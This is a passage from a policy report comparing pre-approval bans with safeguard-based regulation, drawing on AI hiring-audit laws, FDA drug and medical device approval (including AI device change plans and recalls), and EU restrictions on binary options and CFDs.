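Without such a declaration, somebody has to ask, and few people have that job. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030, a business generally has 60 days to correct a violation unless the violation was deliberate or repeated, according to a Chinese-language report by 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. A business that wrongly thought itself exempt can therefore wait to comply until the state sends it a letter. The California Department of Finance expected the first draft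 to cost the state government an extra $66,035 a year in staff and workload, or about $1.26 for each business covered. That sum would hardly pay for one more investigator, though existing staff will do part of the work.

Defenders of these laws can reply that it is too early to judge them. Wright and colleagues' students searched less than five months after New York's law took effect, when few firms offered bias audits and some employers may still have been looking for one. Enforcement in the city is also changing. According to Streetsblog NYC (2025), Mayor Zohran Mamdani promised before taking office to double the department's funding. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the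 department contacts them. A few large penalties could persuade employers who now think they are exempt to reconsider.

But time alone has not improved compliance so far. Of the 25 audit reports from 2023 that Gerchick and colleagues found, only 13 had a successor in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year while the employer uses the tool. The other employers may have stopped using their tools, but outsiders cannot tell. Levine's larger staff could find out by asking employers that have posted nothing how they use their software. The department declined to do this before he arrived.

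## Medicines: banned until a regulator approves them

Selling a new medicine in the United States is illegal until the FDA has approved it for a stated use. A drug company cannot decide for itself that the law doesn't apply to its product, as a New York employer can with its hiring software. Drug approval is the best-studied example of approval before use, and researchers have tried to count both the drugs wrongly approved and the drugs wrongly refused.

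### From the first trial to the pharmacy

A company first tests a compound in cells and animals. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for tests in people, and may begin those tests after 30 days unless the agency objects. Human trials usually have three phases.

| Stage | What the company or FDA wants to know | Usual number of people | Average time | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
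| Phase I | Which doses are safe | 20–100 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | Whether the drug seems to work | Up to several hundred | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Whether it beats a placebo or the usual treatment | 300–3,000 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| FDA review | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | None | 1.3 years | 91% |

The times and success rates are averages for 2011 to 2020 from BIO, the American biotechnology industry's association. They imply that about 8% of the drugs that enter Phase I reach the market, after roughly ten and a half years. The FDA itself rejects few candidates. Most fail earlier, when the company's own trials show that they are ineffective or harmful, so the ban works mainly by making companies find out whether their drugs are safe and effective.

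Testing a drug is expensive. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes the FDA's traditional standard as at least two well-controlled trials. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) cites a median cost of $48 million for a pivotal trial, the kind on which approval depends, and another estimate averaging $255 million for Phase III. Estimates of the total cost per approved drug, including spending on drugs that fail, run from about $1 billion to $2.6 billion. Not all of this is compliance cost, since a careful company would run some of the trials anyway.

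After approving a drug, the FDA collects reports of side effects. It can then require a boxed warning, the most serious kind, on the label, or withdraw the drug. The ban is less strict about new uses of approved drugs than about new drugs, because doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA has never assessed. One 2006 study found that they did so in about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs.

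### Two disasters and two laws

Under the 1938 safety law that followed the sulfanilamide deaths, the FDA had 60 days to object to a new drug and could extend that to 180. If the FDA did nothing, the company could start selling the drug. The law did not require anyone to show that the drug worked.

From 1957, companies in West Germany and dozens of other countries sold thalidomide as a sedative, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. About 10,000 children, most of them outside the United States, were born with severe deformities. The FDA did not approve the drug at the time, because its reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better safety data. But the American company seeking approval had already given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for loosely supervised trials.

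In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also gave the FDA control over human trials and removed the time limit on its decisions. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubted that Congress would have acted without thalidomide, although the old law had kept the drug off the American market. Patients had still received thalidomide through trials, which the new controls addressed. The effectiveness requirement was instead meant to stop people wasting money on drugs that did not live up to their makers' claims.

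### The missing drugs

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of this fall the law had caused, Peltzman built an equation from data for 1948 to 1962. It predicted each year's new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already on the market. With the later figures, the equation gave about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than actually appeared, so he attributed the whole decline to the law.

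Peltzman tested whether the missing drugs would have been useless, in which case losing them would do no harm. He reasoned that expert buyers should have spotted useless drugs first, so he compared hospitals with ordinary pharmacies. In their first year, new drugs from 1960 to 1962 took 14% of pharmacy sales in their categories but only 6% of hospital sales. If the drugs had been useless, the pharmacy share should have fallen towards the hospital share. Instead, the hospital share doubled to 12% within four years, while the pharmacy share stayed at about 14%. Peltzman concluded that most of the drugs were worth having, and that the law cost patients as much as a 5–10% tax on their medicines.

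Peltzman's estimate of the missing drugs depends on a recovery that nobody can observe. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. His equation, based on 15 years of data, attributes that fall to market conditions and predicts that the number would have recovered without the law.

Peltzman also had some evidence that drug quality improved. On a deliberately harsh reading of the American Medical Association's drug guide, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 were of doubtful effect or had a cheaper or better alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964 to 1970. He thought the difference too uncertain, and the money involved too small, to change his conclusion. But he left out combinations of existing drugs, which the guide criticised heavily. When the FDA later reviewed some 3,400 products from before 1962, many of them combinations, it judged about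 1,050 ineffective, even though the market was supposed to penalise ineffective drugs.

*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) tested other explanations for the decline. Chemists might already have made the easy discoveries, thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious, and better toxicology might have made testing more expensive everywhere. All three would also have affected Britain, which began reviewing safety before sale in 1963 but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971.

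Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and to about a third in Britain. If the American figure would otherwise have fallen as much as the British one, the American law roughly halved the productivity of research. Using more careful versions of this comparison, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that regulation had multiplied the cost of each new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3. Regulation accounted for more than a third of the total increase, but far from all of it. The true effect could be larger, because British companies also had to satisfy the FDA to sell in the United States.

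The British comparison mainly measures the effect of the 1962 additions, since both countries checked safety before sale for most of the period. It therefore gives little reason to abolish safety approval. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes an article by Charles Hooper and David Henderson that goes much further than either study, arguing that the 1962 law has led to "six decades of lost lives". That may be true, but showing it would require knowing what the missing drugs would have done for patients, which neither Peltzman nor Grabowski and colleagues measured.

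### Harm that trials miss

Critics on the other side point to drugs such as Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999. In a trial published in 2000, patients on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. The manufacturer, Merck, argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. The FDA had the warning label changed in 2002, but sales continued until September 2004, when a trial against a placebo showed that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The detection lag was more than five years, partly because heart attacks are so common that no single doctor would notice a few more.

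Trials can miss rare side effects simply because they include too few patients. Most pivotal trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, The Hospitalist reported. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 5,000, and 500 people take it in a trial. There is about a 90% chance that none of them will die from it. If five million people then take the drug, it will kill about 1,000 of them.

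*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah, Aminawung and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. For 71 of them, or 32%, the agency later added a boxed warning or issued a safety alert, or the drug left the market for safety reasons. The first such event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Such events were about twice as frequent for drugs that the FDA had approved close to its own deadline, which suggests that hurried reviewers miss problems, although difficult applications may also take longer to review.

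The 32% is not a rate of false approvals, because there were only three withdrawals and a drug with a new warning may still do far more good than harm. The share is higher for cancer drugs that got early approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* counts later safety actions for 36 of 52 drugs from 2011 to 2020. Most of these actions were additions to the label, and safety concerns removed only two drugs from the market.

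### How many mistakes to accept

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated that whether the FDA should be stricter or more lenient depends on the disease. Both sides of this argument assume that it should move in one direction for all drugs. Companies usually design trials so that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. This limit is the same for a deadly cancer and a mild complaint, although the consequences of a mistake are very different.

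An earlier version, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the calculation in full. It gives every disease a severity between 0 and 1 by adding deaths to years of disability and dividing by the number of people affected. Rejecting a drug that works costs each patient the severity of the disease, *s*. Approving a useless drug costs each patient 0.07, an estimate of the harm from side effects. If half of all candidates work, the expected loss from a trial is

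½ × 0.07 × (*Na* + *n*) + ½ × *s* × *N* × (*b* + 0.00004*n*)

where *N* is the number of patients with the disease, *n* the number in each half of the trial, *a* the chance of approving a useless drug and *b* the chance of rejecting a working one. The last term is the cost of delay, because a larger trial keeps everybody waiting longer. Montazerhodjat and Lo then looked for the trial size and the pass mark that make the total loss smallest.

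| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| American patients | 22,670 | 3.7 million |
| Best number in each half of the trial | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Best chance of approving a useless drug | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Chance of approving a working drug | 98.8% | 98.2% |

The version published in 2019 gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. By these figures, the usual 2.5% is much too strict for pancreatic cancer, the deadlier disease, and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

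An example shows where the large number comes from. Suppose 100 useless and 100 working drugs for pancreatic cancer each go through a trial of the recommended size. With the usual pass mark, the FDA approves two or three of the useless drugs and rejects about 19 of the working ones. With the recommended pass mark, it approves 28 useless drugs but rejects only one working drug. Since the loss from rejecting a working drug is ten times the loss from approving a useless one (0.71 against 0.07), the total loss falls by about four-fifths.

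That ratio of ten to one favors new drugs because it counts the rejection of a working drug as if the drug would have relieved the whole burden of the disease, but the model's trial is designed to detect quite a small improvement. If the drug relieved only a tenth of the burden, the two mistakes would do about the same harm, and the optimal chance of a false approval would be much lower. The closest match in the paper's table, a viral pneumonia with a severity of 0.07 and a similarly small number of patients, has an optimal rate of 4.5%.

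A lenient approval threshold would also change which drugs companies choose to test. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* assumes that a trial costs $200 million. If a useless drug would earn $1 billion once the FDA approved it, a 2.5% chance of passing would bring in $25 million on average, far less than the trial costs. A 27.9% chance would bring in $279 million on average, making the trial profitable. Companies would then submit more useless drugs, and the assumption that half of all candidates work would no longer hold. A strict threshold therefore protects patients partly by discouraging companies from testing useless drugs.

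This doesn't refute the case for setting the threshold by severity. A regulator could be more lenient with drugs that treat deadly diseases but would earn little, because companies have less reason to gamble on them. But the acceptable number of false approvals depends on how companies respond to the threshold as well as on how ill the patients are.

### Routes through the ban

The FDA has not adopted different pass marks of this kind, but it lets some patients have drugs before the usual evidence is complete. Under expanded access, a doctor can request an unapproved drug for a seriously ill patient who has no good alternative and cannot join a trial. The FDA allows nearly all such requests, but the company can refuse to supply the drug.

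Emergency use authorisation covers whole populations during a crisis. To grant it, the FDA needs to find only that a product may be effective and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. The agency authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, eight months before full approval, and *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that faster vaccine approval brought unprecedented net benefits. But the agency also mistakenly authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 in March 2020, and revoked the authorisation in June. The vaccine had already been tested in a trial of more than 40,000 people, whereas there was little evidence for hydroxychloroquine.

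Accelerated approval, which began in 1992 in response to the HIV epidemic, is the route with the longest record. It lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious condition based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in another trial. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs gave 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

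Companies have often been slow to finish the confirmatory trials required after early approval. Government inspectors found in 2022 that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished trials were behind schedule. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* follows 166 cancer uses approved early between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 had full approval, after a median of 3.1 years, and 30 had been withdrawn, after a median of 3.8 years. The other 34 had been neither fully approved nor withdrawn.

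Even a fully approved drug may not have been shown to help patients live longer or better. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that this was true of a third of the cancer drugs that got early approval from 2013 to 2017 for delaying the disease's progress and later won full approval.

### Twelve years of Makena

Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, shows how long a false approval can last. The FDA approved it in 2011 based on a trial with 463 women, according to RAPS's *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*. Women who took it were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The FDA considered this reasonably likely to mean healthier babies, but required a second trial to check.

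That trial took eight years. Few American women would risk getting a placebo once they could get the drug, so the researchers recruited most of the roughly 1,700 participants abroad. The result in 2019 was negative. Sales had meanwhile peaked at $387 million in 2017, according to Fierce Pharma's *Covis finally pulls preterm birth drug Makena after 12-year accelerated approval odyssey*. The FDA proposed withdrawal on 5 October 2020. The manufacturer objected, arguing among other things that the drug might still help some groups of women. The agency issued its final decision in April 2023, 30 months after the proposal and four years after the negative trial.

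The company earned money throughout the delay, so it had an incentive to finish the trial late and to fight the result. When drugs need approval before use, the regulator has the most leverage before the sale, while the company still needs that approval. The FDA gives up most of this leverage when it grants accelerated approval, and it then has to prove its case for withdrawal to doctors and patients who have come to rely on the drug.

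Congress tightened the rules in December 2022 by letting the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Under the FDA's draft guidance, a trial is under way if it has begun enrolling people, is making progress and has a realistic completion date. Congress had reason to be strict, since some companies had not enrolled a single patient more than a year after approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*. Companies must now report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA can withdraw approval through a faster procedure.

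The agency's first contested withdrawal under the new powers, of the blood cancer drug Pepaxto, took seven months. It was an easy test because the drug's maker had already stopped selling it in the United States. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, still found 24 overdue follow-up requirements in January 2026. Half were no more than about 4.6 months late, but seven were over a year late.

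The reform also makes early approval harder for small companies. Stealth BioTherapeutics developed a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. It had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher that it would receive on approval. A company in that position cannot fund the trial until its drug is approved. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025 and let enrolment begin afterwards.

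### What makes a drug testable

The system works as well as it does because a drug stays the same. A tablet sold in 2026 contains the same molecule as the one tested ten years earlier, and the manufacturer needs the FDA's agreement to make important changes to the manufacturing process. A trial that costs $48 million can therefore protect patients for decades. That cost would be much harder to justify if the company altered the molecule every month. Medical devices with changing software face this difficulty, as do proposals to license AI models the way the FDA approves drugs.

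A trial also needs something to measure. Deaths and heart attacks are easy to count, but the FDA's most disputed approvals have involved measures that may not matter to patients. In 2016 it approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease in which boys lack the muscle protein dystrophin. Patients on the drug had less than 1% of the normal amount, and important FDA staff thought at least 10% was needed to predict a benefit. Ten years later, the manufacturer, Sarepta, still sells the drug but has not confirmed that it helps.

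The comparison in a trial matters as much as the measurement. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, and ideally neither patients nor doctors know who has which. The two groups then differ only by chance and by the drug. With enough patients, chance alone is unlikely to produce a large difference, but a very rare disease may not have enough patients. Stealth's drug showed no benefit in the randomized part of its trial, and the company then based its case on patients who all knew they were taking it.

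Random assignment also means that nobody has to understand why a drug works. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, when psychiatrists could show that patients improved but could not explain how. It could do so because the trial patients resembled those who would take lithium later, and lithium would act on both groups in the same way.

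## Medical devices: the same regulator using both designs

The FDA requires clinical trials for new drugs but not for most medical devices. A 1976 law divides devices into three classes by risk, with lighter requirements for safer devices. The FDA has since moved some types of device to a class with lighter requirements, so researchers can compare the two designs on similar products under the same regulator.

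### Three classes of device

| Class | Examples | What the company must do before sale | Average cost of dealing with the FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| III (highest risk) | Pacemakers, coronary stents | Prove that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials | $75 million |
| II | Soft contact lenses, digital mammography machines | Show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale | $24 million |
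| I (lowest risk) | Hospital beds, ventilator tubing | Usually just register | No estimate |

The costs come from a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young companies, cited in *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025). The companies reported their own costs and had an interest in lighter rules, so the figures may be too high.

Class III devices need the FDA's approval before use, as drugs do. Class II devices also need the agency's agreement, called "clearance", before a company can sell them, but the company only has to prove that its device is similar to an older one, known as the predicate. The device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any technical differences must not raise new questions about safety or effectiveness. Most class I devices come under a safeguards-based rule. A company can sell them without the FDA's prior agreement if it follows "general controls", such as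 labelling them correctly and reporting serious injuries.

Reclassifying a device from class II to class I therefore usually replaces a prohibition with safeguards, while reclassifying one from class III to class II keeps the prohibition but lowers the standard of proof.

### Moving devices to a lighter class

Rogers studied both kinds of move. For example, the FDA moved daily-wear soft contact lenses from class III to class II but left extended-wear lenses in class III for longer. If patents for daily-wear lenses then rose more than those for extended-wear lenses, the difference estimates the effect of the move. Rogers repeated this comparison for 12 device types that the FDA moved from class III to class II on its own initiative, and for a larger group that it moved from class II to class I. The table gives the preferred estimates, which use comparison devices with similar earlier figures.

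| Yearly average per device type | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 before, 11.6 more after | 16.5 before, 10.4 more after (could be chance) |
| New firms | 0.07 before, 0.42 more after (first FDA applications) | 7.5 before, 5.4 more after (first patents) |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | About 27% lower |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 before, 3.0 more after | 0.14 before, 1.8 fewer than expected after |

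The first move had a large effect on innovation. Patents more than doubled, applications to sell new devices quadrupled, and the least experienced companies increased their applications most. The second move's effect on prices is less certain. Rogers used a language model to match devices to medical procedures, but when human coders did the matching, the estimated fall in prices was only about 13%.

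Rogers concludes that serious injuries did not systematically increase after moves to class II. But in the preferred comparison, reported hospitalisations rose by more than chance would easily explain. The increases in the other two comparisons were about the same size but had wider margins of error. More patients probably used these devices as more came on sale, so the risk to each patient may not have risen. Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to data on how often doctors used them, too few to settle the question.

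The apparent improvement in safety after moves to class I is also doubtful. Reported hospitalisations averaged only 0.14 a year before the move, so the estimated fall of 1.8 must mean that they rose much less than for comparison devices. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version, points out that the FDA's injury database expanded during the 1990s, when many of these moves took place. Manufacturers' reports entered it only from 1996. If the expansion added more reports for the comparison devices, the devices moved to class I would seem to have become safer. Rogers replies that the result also holds after adjusting for device use, where data exist. Rogers adds that a later move in 2015 produced no such improvement, although a general reporting problem might have made one appear then too.

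Rogers attributes the improvement to legal liability. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave companies a partial defence against injury claims, and they lost that defence when a device moved to class I. Safety improved most at large firms, which cannot easily escape damages through bankruptcy. The makers of the devices moved in 2015 had no such defence to lose. If this explanation is right, the lighter rule worked because injured patients could sue. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance.

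The effect of moving a device type to a lighter class also depends on the type's age. In a linear estimate, moving a type from class III to class II no longer increases the share of reports that involve serious injuries once the type is about 30 years old. For a move to class I, the age is 63. More than 80% of class III device types are over 30, so Rogers thinks many could move to a lighter class. Fiedler doubts that the class III results apply so widely, because the FDA chose devices with unusually low risks to reclassify.

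### The cost of going first

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a type of high-risk device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the process than those that followed, which implies roughly 28 months instead of 21. Stern estimates that such a delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing the device to market.

The comparison uses the followers' waiting time to estimate how long the pioneer would have waited if the FDA had known what to ask for. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and they fell after the FDA published guidance on what an application should contain. An earlier version of the paper, Stern (2014), which covered approvals from 1977 to 2007, estimated the fall at about 40%. This evidence suggests that the pioneer's longer wait was not simply the extra review that an unfamiliar device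 deserves.

The pioneer therefore pays to learn what its competitors then use for free. Small firms are less likely to be pioneers, and the cost of waiting is a plausible reason.

### How much testing is worth

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, estimated how much patients benefit from the wait. They studied coronary stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery, from 2004 to 2013. In Europe, private certifiers checked mainly that a stent was safe, while the FDA also required proof that it was effective. On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier.

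Some stents were on sale in Europe while they were going through American trials. European doctors' use of these stents became steadier and increased over time, but their use of other stents did neither. Grennan and Town infer that doctors learned from the trials and valued what they learned.

They then built a model in which each extra month of testing makes doctors more certain about a stent but delays it and costs the company $1.6 million. The best trial length was 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, which is close to American practice. Adopting it would have raised the benefit to European patients by 5–7%, or by 2–3% if the model allows for what Europeans already learned from American trials.

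These figures rest on the assumptions that doctors' choices reveal how good a stent is, that trials of the untested stents would have been just as informative, and that companies know no more than doctors after the first small trials. If companies knew more and hid bad results, compulsory testing would be worth more than estimated. The study also cannot estimate the value of safety testing, because both systems required it.

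The value of extra testing depends heavily on how much doctors already know. If stents had varied half as much in quality, extra testing would have raised the benefit to patients by at most 0.2%. This helps reconcile the study with Rogers's results, because the FDA mostly moved devices whose risks it understood well.

Grennan and Town also considered shorter trials combined with closer monitoring after sale. If monitoring were free and as informative as a trial, the extra trials would be unnecessary and the total benefit could rise by up to 18%. But in their data, doctors learned practically nothing from ordinary use, because nobody systematically linked stents to patients' results.

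The EU has since tightened its device rules. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that the resulting delays reduce innovation was based largely on manufacturers' own accounts until 2026.

### How small similarities add up

Clearance by similarity lets small changes add up, a weakness that an average does not reveal. Suppose each new version of an implant is 5% thinner than the one before. The FDA compares each version with its predicate and finds only a small difference. After ten such changes, the implant is 40% thinner than the first version, and nobody has compared the two. The first version may not have gone through a trial, because devices on sale before the 1976 law can serve as predicates. A company can also cite one predicate for the material and another for the shape, even if no patient has ever received the combination.

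DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold the ASR XL, a hip implant in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup. As the parts wore, they released metal particles that damaged surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. British records showed that around one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. The FDA had cleared the ASR XL without a clinical trial. In 2013 Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its predicates in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 95 devices going back more than five decades.

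DePuy also wanted to sell Americans a version that used the same cup but preserved more of the patient's thigh bone. That version was in class III, so the company had to submit clinical data, and the FDA refused approval in 2009. The ASR XL stayed on the market until 2010. The FDA treated the two versions differently largely because it had asked for different evidence.

Surgical mesh followed a similar path from hernia repair to pelvic organ prolapse, in which the bladder or womb drops into the vagina. In 1996 the FDA cleared ProteGen, a mesh sling for incontinence. Boston Scientific recalled it in 1999 because of injuries, but the recall did not cancel the clearance of later products that had cited ProteGen as a predicate. In a 2017 study, Heneghan and colleagues traced 61 mesh products for prolapse back to ProteGen and a mesh from 1985. None of the 61 was supported by a randomised trial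 when the FDA cleared it. Some women suffered chronic pain when the mesh wore through tissue. The FDA moved mesh for vaginal prolapse repair to class III in 2016 and ordered the last two manufacturers to stop selling it in 2019, 17 years after the first clearance for that use.

These cases do not show how often clearance fails, because researchers chose them for their bad results. Class III does not fully prevent the problem either. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, reached the market in 2004 as a change to an approved product, without a new trial in patients. Medtronic stopped selling it in 2007 because the wires could fracture. By then, doctors had implanted about 268,000 of them.

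### Approving changes in advance

Software can change much faster than an implant. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the device rules assume a product will stay largely the same after review. A company needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the company itself first decides which changes qualify.

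For an AI device, a company can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, listing the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass and the risks involved. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the company can release any new version that stays within the plan and passes the tests. The FDA published its recommendations for these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued them in August 2025. The plan combines the two designs, because the company needs approval for the range of changes but only has to follow agreed safeguards within that range.

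One program that has used such a plan is Fibresolve, which checks chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious lung disease. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients.

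| | Minimum in the plan | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the program identified | More than 30% | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it whom the program correctly ruled out | More than 80% | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The company also had to show that the new version was no more than ten percentage points worse than the old one on either measure. For identifying the disease, the likely difference ranged from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so the update passed.

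The fixed minimums keep a series of updates, each losing a few points within the ten-point margin, from ending far below the original. To show at the usual 5% significance level that it identifies more than 30% of patients with the disease, a new version must find at least 33 of the 83, only one fewer than the first version did. Clearance by similarity has no such minimum, which is how the chain behind the ASR XL could grow so long.

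The evidence for the update itself is modest. The improvement could be due to chance, and three of the study's five authors work for the manufacturer. Reusing the same 300 patients makes the comparison fair, but if the company tests many versions on them, it may choose one that works well for those patients but less well for others.

Few companies use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%).

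Dabek and colleagues could not identify the reason. One possibility is that companies cannot predict their most useful changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises this objection to an EU proposal for similar plans, because a plan covers only changes the manufacturer foresees when applying. An entirely new method might still need a separate review.

### Recalls of AI devices

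By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, according to *AEGIS*. Nearly all AI devices go through clearance by similarity, which does not require testing on new patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 such devices a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by similarity. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation.

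A later study found a similar pattern, but its cause was less certain. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 devices by August 2024, including 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that a typical radiology device had a first-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped widely.

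Some of these recalls may have little to do with AI. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone programs. The low figure for standalone programs doesn't prove they are safe, because a recall requires somebody to notice a fault. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner and its software then finds 80 of every 100 tumours instead of 90. Each missed tumour looks like an ordinary mistake. According to *AEGIS*, nobody has to report a gradual decline of this kind to the FDA.

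Poor monitoring was one reason the FDA recently refused to replace clearance with safeguards for some radiology software. Harrison.ai, which makes such software, asked the agency in October 2025 to let companies that already had clearance for one product release others of the same type without clearance. In return, the companies would monitor the products after sale, train users and disclose more information. Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* argues that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States and blames regulation. But the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, so hospitals must also have other reasons for not using them.

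The radiologists' society RSNA objected that the exemption would have covered entirely new products as well as small updates. The FDA refused the request on 1 April 2026. According to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review, the agency was concerned about uneven performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. Harrison.ai's proposal relied on companies to find a slow decline in accuracy themselves, because the FDA's injury reports would not reveal it.

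## Retail derivatives in Europe: one product banned, a similar one restricted

On 22 May 2018, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national financial regulators, adopted different rules for two competing products. It banned the sale of binary options to retail customers (people who are not professional investors), but let firms keep selling those customers contracts for difference (CFDs) as long as certain protections were in place.

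### Two ways to bet on a price

Both products let people bet on the price of a currency, share or commodity without owning it. A binary option is a yes-or-no bet. Suppose a customer bets €100 that the euro will rise against the dollar over the next five minutes. She gets €180 back if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. If the chances are even, she loses €10 per bet on average, and she would have to be right 56% of the time to break even. The more bets she places, the more likely she is to be behind overall.

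A contract for difference (CFD) pays the difference between an asset's price when the customer opens the trade and its price when she closes it. She puts down a deposit, called the margin, that is only a fraction of the value of her position. The ratio of the position to the margin is the leverage. The price is roughly as likely to move for her as against her, but she pays fees on the whole position, including the part she has in effect borrowed.

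Studies by national regulators found that 74–89% of retail CFD accounts lost money, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per customer, according to ESMA's *Additional information on the agreed product intervention measures* (2018). ESMA gave no comparable figure for binary options in that document and based its argument on how the bet is structured.

### One trade at two limits

Before the 2018 decision, some firms offered leverage of up to 500:1. The decision capped it at 30:1 for the main currency pairs. The table compares the two levels for a customer who has €1,000 and bets on the euro with the maximum leverage. It assumes that opening and closing the trade costs 0.01% of the position, and only the row for trading costs includes this amount.

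| | Leverage of 500:1 | Leverage of 30:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the position | €500,000 | €30,000 |
| Cost of opening and closing it | €50 | €3 |
| Loss if the euro falls by 0.1% | €500 | €30 |
| Fall that uses up half her money | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Loss in a sudden fall of 5% | €25,000 | €1,000 |

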